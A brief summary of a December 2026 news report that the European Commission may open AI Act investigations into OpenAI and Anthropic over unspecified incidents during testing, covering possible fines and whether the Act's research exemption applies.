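Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reported on December 6 that the European Commission could open formal investigations into both companies that month or in January. The Commission had so far only asked them for information and was assessing their replies. It can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales for breaking the EU's AI Act. The Act exempts research, and legal experts have questioned whether it covers incidents that happened during tests. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.
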